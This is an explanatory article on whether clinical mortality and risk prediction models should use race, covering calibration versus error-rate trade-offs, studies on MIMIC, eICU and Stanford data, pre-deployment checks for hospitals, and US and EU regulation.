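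In The EDU Ledger's *A new paper defends the use of race in medicine*, critics Jones and Cerdeña argue that doctors who use race legitimize the idea that race is real. Manski and Mullahy reply that the need to use race is temporary.

In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of leaving race out. They used records of 4,230 patients in Southern California to predict whether cancer would return within three years of surgery. It returned in 9.5% of White patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of Black, Hispanic and Asian patients.

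The model without race was well calibrated overall, but for Black patients it tended to overestimate low risks and underestimate high ones. The calibration slope, which should be 1, was 1.51 for this group. Adding race brought it to 1.09, while the overall AUROC stayed at 0.75.

Adding race had mixed effects on decisions. At a risk threshold of 5%, it reduced the share of recurrences the model missed from 12.0% to 9.2% for Hispanic patients and from 10.0% to 1.6% for Asian patients, but raised it from 3.1% to 7.9% for White patients. The largest difference between groups in false positive rates grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points.

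Khor and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which weighs correctly flagged patients against false alarms. Including race raised net benefit, as a share of the maximum possible, for Hispanic and Asian patients but lowered it from 72.5% to 70.9% for Black patients, whose calibration had improved most. Training a separate model for each group lowered the overall AUROC to 0.73, probably because the smaller groups had too few patients. The study supports the claim that omitting race can harm calibration, but not that including it would improve decisions for every group.

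### An example with a treatment threshold

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical clinical inputs. The hospital recorded a complication in 10% of the 700 patients from one racial group and in 6% of the 300 from another. A model without race predicts the average, (70 + 18) / 1,000 = 8.8%, for everyone. A model with race predicts 10% for the larger group and 6% for the smaller one. If doctors treat patients with a predicted risk of at least 8%, they treat everyone when they use the model without race, but only the larger group when they use the model with race.

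*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to value these decisions. One unit is the benefit of treating a patient who would otherwise have the complication. If the expected benefit of treatment equals its harms and costs at a risk of 8%, those harms and costs are 0.08 units per patient, so treating someone with a true risk of r is worth r − 0.08 units.

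| True risk in the smaller group | Value of treating all 300 (model without race) | Value of treating none (model with race) | Better model for this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 18 − 24 = −6 | 0 | with race |
| 10% | 30 − 24 = +6 | 0 | without race |

If 6% is the true risk, the model without race leads doctors to overtreat the smaller group. Adding race then spares these patients treatment that would, on average, do them more harm than good. The larger group gets the same treatment with either model.

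Now suppose that both groups have a true risk of 10%, but the hospital recorded only 18 of the 30 complications in the smaller group. Under the model with race, all 300 patients in that group go without a treatment that would have helped them on average. The model without race still underestimates their risk, at 8.8%, but the estimate is high enough for them to get the treatment. The break-even point is a true risk of 8%, or 24 complications, so these patients would be better off with the model that omits race if the hospital missed more than a quarter of their complications.

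Researchers can't tell from the hospital's records which explanation is right, because the model with race matches the recorded outcomes perfectly in both cases. They would need other evidence, such as a follow-up study that looked for missed complications.

When illness is missing from the inputs rather than the outcome, the race column can partly make up for the gap. Under-recording of the outcome is less of a problem for mortality models than for models that predict a diagnosis, because a hospital is unlikely to miss a death on its wards.

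The effect of leaving race out also depends on the treatment threshold. At 5%, doctors would treat everyone under either model. At 9%, they would treat nobody under the model without race, and the larger group would lose a worthwhile treatment.

A shortage of treatment can change which group is worse off. Suppose treatment is worthwhile at any risk above 2%, but the hospital has only 700 doses. The model without race can't rank these patients, so the hospital draws lots, and about 210 doses go to the smaller group. The model with race ranks the larger group higher, so that group gets all 700 doses and the smaller group gets none. If the predictions are correct, the doses then reach 70 people who would have had the complication, instead of about 62.

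### Deciding case by case

Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues (2024) treat these situations separately in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*. Their panel of 14 experts agreed on 31 premises and recommendations, each with at least 75% support.

A patient choosing a treatment usually wants the most accurate prediction possible, because overtreatment and undertreatment can both do harm. For these decisions, the panel would allow a model to use race only if its effect is statistically robust, independent of other information doctors can obtain, and large enough to change some decisions.

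When a hospital rations care, patients want the prediction that gives them priority, whether or not it is accurate. For these decisions, the panel recommends basing the choice to include race mainly on whether it would reduce disparities. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, had argued that much of the reluctance to use race in medicine comes from such decisions, including who gets a loan or stays in jail, and doesn't apply to a patient's choice about taking a statin.

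A mortality prediction in intensive care could serve either purpose. A family deciding whether to continue treatment needs an accurate estimate. If a hospital uses the same estimate to allocate beds, a high predicted risk could move a patient up or down the queue, depending on whether the policy favours the sickest patients or those most likely to survive.

The panel also wants developers to explain why they considered race and to check whether the outcome means the same thing in every group. By these standards, the published evidence doesn't justify including race in a MIMIC mortality model used for treatment choices. The retraining tests on intensive-care deaths have not shown a robust, independent effect of race. The effect was consistent in the emergency data, but the outcome there was hospital admission, not death.

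*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) recommends that decision tools consider structural racism and social conditions instead of using race as a proxy for biology. Following this recommendation would require better data than the county averages researchers have linked to MIMIC, which did not improve the models' AUROC.

### How often race changes a decision

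Coots and colleagues found that including race often matters less for decisions than for predictions. They compared predictions with and without race for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Leaving race out made the predictions substantially miscalibrated for some groups, but 95% to 98% of people would get the same recommendation with or without it.

Most people whose recommendation changed had risks near the threshold, where treatment makes little difference on average. For heart disease, including race added 2.0 units of net benefit per 10,000 people to the 388 that the model without race already provided. The gain was much larger when treatment was scarce. If only people with a heart-disease risk above 12% could get statins, Black patients would gain about 80 units per 10,000.

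These results depend on the models with race being correct, so they don't cover under-recorded illness. The argument also depends on the threshold reflecting a real balance of harms and benefits. A default alarm threshold may not reflect one, and errors close to it could then have serious consequences. Adding race lowered the MIMIC admission model's recall for Black and Hispanic patients, which Licoppe and colleagues warned could mean more missed or delayed admissions.

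Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, studied a calculator that estimates whether a feverish child has a urinary infection. Its developers had replaced race with the duration of the fever and any history of infection. The new version detected infections more equally in Black and non-Black children.

It also changed who would need a catheter for a urine sample. Of 112 Black children, 27 newly needed one and 7 no longer did. Of 180 other children, 8 newly needed one and 35 no longer did. But the average expected value of the outcomes hardly changed, going from 0.9504 to 0.9499.

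The gap in expected value between the groups shrank from 0.015 to 0.007, which Anderson and colleagues report was not a statistically significant change (p = 0.44). That is hard to reconcile with their other figures, because the change is three times its reported standard deviation. They also based the value of each outcome on financial costs, which may not capture a child's discomfort. The study gives a good reason to measure outcomes as well as error rates, but it is weak evidence that removing race made no difference to children.

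### Why calibration and error rates conflict

A perfectly calibrated model will usually have different error rates in groups with different outcome rates. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 20% or 5%, both figures are correct, and doctors flag everyone above 10%. The group with a larger share of patients at 20% will have a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate.

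| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 20% risk (flagged) | 200 | 600 |
| Patients with a 5% risk (not flagged) | 800 | 400 |
| Deaths | 80 | 140 |
| Recall | 40 of 80 (50%) | 120 of 140 (86%) |
| False positive rate | 160 of 920 (17%) | 480 of 860 (56%) |

The model makes the same prediction for patients with the same risk, but recall and the false positive rate are both much higher in Group B because more of its patients are at high risk.

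Equalising recall would mean treating patients with the same risk differently. To lower Group B's recall to 50%, doctors would have to leave 250 of its 600 high-risk patients unflagged and miss another 50 deaths. Group B's false positive rate would then be 33%, still almost twice that of Group A.

The general relationship is

false positive rate = recall × p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision

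where p is the group's death rate and precision is the share of flagged patients who die. If two groups have the same recall and precision but different death rates, their false positive rates must differ. A calibrated model can match both recall and false positive rates across such groups only if it predicts perfectly.

Ladin and colleagues illustrate this with 2 million simulated patients and a model that is correct by design. The average risk was 7.1% in one group and 13.0% in the other. Calibration was perfect and the AUROCs were nearly equal, but recall was 42% in the first group and 78% in the second. They therefore recommend calibration and AUROC for checking whether a model is valid in each group. A gap in recall doesn't prove that a model is faulty, but it may still matter to a hospital that wants to find deteriorating patients equally often in every group.

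### How the corrections work

**Reweighting** gives some patients more influence during training. If a group makes up 10% of the records, the developer might count each of its errors five times. Oversampling has a similar effect. It duplicates records or, as Cross and colleagues describe, creates artificial patients who resemble real ones. Both methods can help a model learn about small groups. But if the developer oversamples patients who died, the predicted risks will be too high unless someone recalibrates them.

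**Constraints on error rates** add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

A larger penalty weight λ makes the groups' error rates more equal but limits how closely the model can fit the data. If the groups' death rates differ, the penalty can also move predicted risks away from the observed frequencies.

**Removing demographic information** means deleting inputs that correlate with the attribute, or subtracting the attribute from the model's internal representation. Either method can also remove clinical information. For example, deleting every input related to age could remove signs of frailty.

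**Separate thresholds** leave the model unchanged but flag patients at a different predicted risk in each group. This doesn't affect calibration or AUROC, but the hospital has to know each patient's group when deciding, and two patients with the same predicted risk may get different care.

### Results on MIMIC

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning-based mortality prediction in critically ill patients with hypertension*, tried three corrections on six models to reduce differences between men and women, not between racial groups. They selected from MIMIC-IV 88,084 patients with high blood pressure, 3.9% of whom died in hospital.

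The table shows the gap between men's and women's error rates, in percentage points, for models with all the inputs. This gap combines differences in recall and in false positive rates.

| Model | No correction | Correlated inputs removed | Constraint in training | Adjusted thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Random forest | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 11.4 |
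| Support vector machine | 5.5 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Gradient boosting | 5.8 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| LSTM | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Most of the changes are too small to distinguish from chance. The constraint reduced the gap for gradient boosting, the most accurate model, from 5.8 to 3.4 points, but the confidence intervals (1.9 to 10.5 and 0.8 to 8.0) overlap heavily. Adjusting the thresholds of the random forest produced the largest change, widening its gap from 1.6 to 11.4 points, perhaps because thresholds that suited the training data did not suit new patients.

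Zhang and colleagues suggest that such corrections can improve fairness "without sacrificing predictive performance", but they report no accuracy figures for the corrected models and did not check calibration by group. It is therefore unknown whether these three corrections make predictions less accurate or less well calibrated.

Zhang and colleagues do report the effect of a simpler change, which was to reduce the inputs from more than 400 to the 30 with the highest SHAP attribution scores. Those 30 apparently included neither sex nor race. For gradient boosting, the AUROC fell only from 0.968 to 0.963, and the gap between men and women shrank from 5.8 to 3.6 points. But for the multilayer perceptron, the gap grew from 2.6 to 4.4 points.

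These AUROCs probably overstate the models' performance in practice, because the 30 inputs include the length of the hospital stay, which doctors know only after it ends. The test data also seem unrepresentative. The reported accuracy figures and their margins of error imply about 1,400 test patients, of whom a little under half died. If the training data had the same mix, the predicted risks would be far too high for ordinary patients.

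Sex is also an easier case than race. In this study, 4.0% of men and 3.9% of women died, so equal calibration and equal error rates hardly conflict. The death rate was 2.1% for Black patients, 3.5% for White patients and 4.2% for Asian patients, so equalising error rates by race would probably worsen calibration more.

Other MIMIC results are also mixed. Cross and colleagues cite a MIMIC-III mortality study in which the imbalance between racial groups contributed to recall as low as 25%. But balancing the groups in the emergency data hardly changed how much adding race widened the gap between their predictions. On chest X-rays, the corrections that made errors more equal also worsened calibration.

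### Choices that attribution scores can inform

Attribution scores can help developers decide what to test. A high score for the race column is a reason to retrain the model without it, and a high score for "unknown" race is a reason to check how the hospital collects that entry. Scores can also reveal inputs that don't belong in the model, such as length of stay.

Scores for how much race changes a prediction can't show whether race should stay in the model. In the threshold example, the model with race predicts a risk of 10% for the larger group and 6% for the smaller one, whether the smaller group is healthier or the hospital missed complications in that group. The average prediction is 8.8%, so race raises the larger group's predicted risk by 1.2 points and lowers the smaller group's by 2.8. These scores are the same in both cases, but including race helps the smaller group if it is healthier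 and harms it if its complications were missed.

For the same reason, a score can't be used to answer Vyas and colleagues' question about a causal mechanism. Ladin and colleagues note that a variable's effect in a valid prediction model can even have the opposite sign to its true causal effect. Zhang and colleagues argue that their selection of inputs guards against spurious correlations, partly because the top inputs have known medical links to death and ranked similarly in all six models. But the rankings could also be similar because the models were trained on the same records and rely on the same spurious correlation.

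A low attribution score is not enough to justify keeping or deleting the race column, since race scored low in the emergency data and still affected recall. Attribution scores also cannot be used to choose between equal calibration and equal error rates, because that choice depends on how much a missed death or a false alarm harms patients.

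## What to check before a hospital uses such a model

A hospital considering a mortality model trained on MIMIC should first test it on its own patients, because the link between race and death varies between hospitals. *Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022) compared about 21,000 ICU stays in MIMIC-III, which comes from a Boston hospital, with 6,407 at Stanford's hospital in California. Hispanic patients died less often than White patients in Boston but more often at Stanford.

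| Recorded race | Share of stays, MIMIC-III | Death rate, MIMIC-III | Share of stays, Stanford | Death rate, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 71.2% | 12.9% | 52.5% | 8.7% |
| Black | 9.5% | 9.2% | 5.5% | 9.3% |
| Hispanic | 3.2% | 8.1% | 15.8% | 11.4% |
| Asian | 2.3% | 13.8% | 13.8% | 11.9% |
| Other | 13.8% | 18.7% | 12.4% | 13.5% |

These are raw rates, so differences in age or illness may explain the reversal. But a model that had learned in Boston to lower the predicted risk of Hispanic patients would do the same at Stanford, where they died more often than the average patient.

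### One model at two hospitals

Röösli and colleagues tested a benchmark model that several dozen research teams had used for comparison. The model, an LSTM, predicts death in hospital from 17 measurements over the first 48 hours in the ICU. It does not use race, sex, age or insurance as inputs.

| | Trained and tested on MIMIC-III | Trained on MIMIC-III, tested at Stanford | Trained and tested at Stanford |
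|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
| AUPRC | 0.499 | 0.408 | 0.500 |
| Recall | 25.5% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Accuracy | 89.6% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

When the Boston model was tested at Stanford, its accuracy rose slightly while every other measure in the table fell. Accuracy is uninformative here because predicting survival for every Stanford patient would be correct 89.8% of the time.

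Calibration also worsened. At Stanford, the model predicted an average risk of 7.0%, or about 450 deaths, but 10.2% of patients died, or about 650. Recall was low partly because the alarm threshold was set at a predicted risk of 50%, which few patients reach.

The two hospitals also differed in how often they recorded some measurements. Height was missing for 81% of the Boston (MIMIC) stays and 10% of the Stanford stays. The verbal part of the coma scale, a bedside test of consciousness, was missing for 1% of the Boston stays and 15% of the Stanford stays.

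On MIMIC, the model ranked Black patients less accurately than White patients, and Medicaid patients less accurately than those with private insurance. The insurance gap disappeared at Stanford, but the gap between Black and White patients remained. The model did not use race as an input, so removing race could not have closed that gap.

These comparisons involve few deaths. The MIMIC test set included about 30 deaths among Black patients, and the Stanford data included 33. With 33 deaths, an AUROC of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.09. Finding the gap at both hospitals is better evidence than either result alone.

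Röösli and colleagues also report that the gap grew when they retrained the model at Stanford. Their margins of error imply a test set with about 100 deaths, only about four of them among Black patients, so this result is weak evidence. The retrained model's average predicted risk was closest to the real death rate for Black patients, even though it was worst at ranking them by risk. A model can predict the right number of deaths in a group and still be poor at identifying who will die.

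### Moving models between the eICU hospitals

Tests on eICU, which covers many hospitals, suggest that Stanford is not a special case. Researchers trained a simple mortality model at each of the ten hospitals with the most stays, then tested it at the other nine. The inputs were age, 12 clinical measurements and whether the patient was admitted for planned surgery. The median AUROC was 0.80. The median calibration slope was 0.85, below the ideal of 1, which means the predictions were too extreme.

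The researchers also treated Black, Hispanic and Asian patients as one group and compared the share of deaths each model missed in that group with the share it missed among everyone else. The median gap was 9 percentage points, and the middle half of the tests had gaps of 5 to 17 points. The group with the larger share of missed deaths differed between models. Chance accounts for some of this variation, since one hospital had only 74 minority patients. AUROC and calibration across all patients did not show which models had large gaps.

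Pooling hospitals by region brought the median calibration slope to 0.97 and reduced the median gap in missed deaths to 4 points. The regional models also had about three times as much training data, so pooling may not explain all of the improvement.

To look for causes, the researchers used an algorithm that infers possible causal links from statistical patterns. It linked race directly to nine of the model's inputs, and linked four of those nine directly to the hospital as well. The same blood pressure or laboratory result may therefore correspond to different risks for the same racial group at different hospitals, though this explanation is tentative. The overall difference between two hospitals' data correlated only weakly with the loss of accuracy, so comparing datasets cannot replace testing the model.

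### Check 1: the decision and its timing

The hospital should first write down who will see the score, when they will see it and what they will do differently. These answers determine which errors matter and whether race could be a legitimate input.

Timing matters because much of a patient's record reflects what doctors already suspect. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lactate test that a doctor orders because a patient seems to be getting worse. A model may legitimately use the order, which is already in the record, but if it depends on such orders, it can't warn doctors before they become worried.

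They propose two questions for a hospital to answer before deployment:

1. Does the information behind the model's performance exist at the moment when support is most needed?
2. Has anyone adequately tested the model under the conditions in which the hospital will use it, if those differ from the original ones?

Their main example is an early version of a commercial sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital record software. Its AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers also excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than random guessing. Part of the drop may be due to the change in which patients remained in the analysis. An updated version's AUROC fell by only about 0.02 in a similar test, so hospitals need to check each model separately.

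Hospitals should ask these questions for each racial group. In the pulse oximetry data described earlier, doctors ordered arterial blood tests half as often for Black patients as for White patients. If oximeters read too high for Black patients, doctors may become worried later than they otherwise would, and if a model relies on their orders, its output would also change later.

### Check 2: the outcome

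The next step is to check whether the recorded outcome means the same thing in every group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in each of two groups die within 30 days. In one group, 10 of those deaths happen after discharge, and in the other, 30 do. A model trained only on deaths in hospital will learn risks of 9% and 7%, although the true 30-day risk is 10% in both groups. Linking hospital records to death certificates would reveal the difference.

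For outcomes that depend on a diagnosis, the hospital would need to review a sample of records from each group for missed cases.

### Check 3: recall and calibration in each group

The hospital should then calculate recall and calibration for each group, with confidence intervals. The margin of error for recall depends on the number of deaths in the group, not the number of patients:

margin = 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / deaths)

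Suppose the true recall is 80% and the hospital wants to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. It needs a sample that includes 62 deaths (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² = 61.5, rounded up). The table converts deaths into ICU stays using the 9.3% death rate of Black patients at Stanford.

| Deaths in the group | Margin of error for recall | ICU stays needed |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 14 points | 354 |
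| 62 | 10 points | 667 |
| 246 | 5 points | 2,645 |

Stanford took nearly five years to accumulate 354 stays by Black patients, so it would need almost nine to reach 667. By then, treatment and equipment would have changed. Hospitals that use the same model could pool their results, but the eICU tests suggest that a pooled figure might not apply to each hospital. For a small group, a hospital may have to accept a wide margin of error and report that margin with the result.

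Calibration has the same problem. If the true risk is 9.3%, chance alone could produce between about 22 and 44 deaths in 354 stays. A model that predicted 25 deaths when 33 occurred might be perfectly calibrated or might seriously underestimate the group's risk.

### Check 4: dependence on the race entry

If the model uses race as an input, the hospital should test how much the predictions depend on it. A hospital that built its own model can retrain it many times with and without race. A hospital that bought a closed model can usually run it on copies of old records with the race entries shuffled or changed.

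If the predictions shift and the outcome passed the second check, the hospital should check which version better matches outcomes in the affected group. The model may still use proxies for demographic attributes even if its predictions don't shift.

### Check 5: the cause of a gap

Attribution scores are useful for deciding where to look once the hospital has found a gap. Average scores for whole groups are a poor guide because they depend on the baseline input. Comparing scores within one group works better, for example between Black patients whose deaths the model predicted and those whose deaths it missed.

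Suppose the patients the model missed have unusually low attribution scores for the coma scale, and staff recorded the scale less often for them. The hospital can fill in the missing values from the notes and run the model again. Missing data was part of the cause if recall improves, and the attribution scores pointed to the wrong input if it doesn't.

### Check 6: a silent trial

Old records are often more complete than the data a model receives during a patient's stay. Yang, Jiao and colleagues therefore recommend a silent trial, in which the model runs on live data but staff don't see its scores. The trial can reveal late laboratory results, missing inputs and patients who get no score. The hospital should also break these problems down by race.

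Before using the model, the hospital can also correct its overall calibration. At Stanford, raising all the predicted risks would have removed the average error without changing how the model ranked patients. The hospital would then have to recheck calibration in each group, because a correction that removes the average error may make predictions worse for some groups.

A silent trial can't show whether the scores help patients. To find that out, a hospital would need to compare patients whose doctors see the scores with similar patients whose doctors don't, for instance by introducing the model in one ward at a time.

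### Check 7: monitoring after launch

Once doctors act on a model's scores, the outcomes become harder to interpret. If an alarm leads to treatment that saves a patient, the alarm looks false in the records because the patient survived. This can make the model seem least accurate for the demographic group it helps most.

Deaths in small groups accumulate too slowly to give early warning of a problem with the model. Each month, the hospital can instead compare groups by average predicted risk, how often inputs are missing, and the share of alarms that staff override. A sudden change in one group, or any update to the model, is a reason to repeat the checks the hospital made before using it.

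### How many hospitals test for bias

Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, 61% of those hospitals tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that testing on local data was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or had developed their own models.

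ONC, the federal office for health information technology, analysed a 2024 survey in which 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 57% had tested all or most of their models for bias, up from 44% in 2023. Another 17% had tested some or a few, and 21% didn't know. The 44% in Nong and colleagues' study matches ONC's 2023 figure for "all or most" models, so it probably doesn't mean the other 56% did no testing.

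About half of the hospitals responded to the survey, and they assessed their own work. The published results don't show what counted as a bias test. A hospital that compared AUROC between men and women could presumably report that it had tested for bias without having looked at race.

### The American anti-discrimination rule

The main American rule on race in these models is section 92.210 of the federal health regulations, issued in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act. It applies to "patient care decision support tools", whether automated or not (DLA Piper, 2024), so it covers paper scoring charts as well as neural networks. Any provider that receives Medicare payments must comply.

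*Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the use of these tools. Hospitals must also make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these attributes, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The requirements took effect on 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025).

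The rule doesn't prohibit race as an input, and it requires no test and sets no maximum gap between groups. Hospitals must identify tools with inputs that "measure" race, but this duty might not cover a model that infers race from vital signs or notes. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a model, but the hospital might not know there was a problem.

A new federal rule may also weaken protection against unintended discrimination. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains that the health department will no longer use disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent, to establish discrimination under Title VI, the civil-rights law on race discrimination in federally funded programmes. Section 92.210 belongs to a separate set of rules, but the Affordable Care Act's ban on race discrimination refers back to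 Title VI, so the change could affect how the government enforces that ban.

### The end of federal model labels

Until late December 2026, another federal rule helps hospitals find out what a model uses. Since January 2025, it has required developers of certified record software to provide 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its training data, validation and known risks. HIMSS's *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023) describes the original requirement, which includes disclosing whether a tool uses certain demographic data.

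ONC removed this requirement in October 2026, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools. Both changes take effect on 28 December, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC argued that doctors rarely opened the labels, that compliance discouraged investment, and that safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the anti-discrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters pointed out that the labels were mainly for the hospital staff who choose and oversee such tools.

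After the removal, hospitals must still make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, but software developers no longer have to tell them which tools do. Nonalgorithmic adds that many tools built into record software fall outside FDA review. It recommends that hospitals' contracts require developers to provide the same 31 facts, and to provide them again with every update. A contract could also require developers to report results by racial group, including the number of deaths in each, and to let the hospital run the model on altered records.

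### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the responsibility on developers, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date covers uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage. The later date covers AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, so it is more likely to apply to an ICU mortality model.

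Developers will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must also suit the people and places where the system will be used, which would be hard to show for a model trained only on patients from one Boston hospital. Developers may process data on ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions.

Neither the Act nor the American rule prohibits race as an input or sets a maximum gap in recall or calibration between groups. Developers and hospitals will still have to decide how large a gap is acceptable and whether they have enough deaths in each group to measure it.
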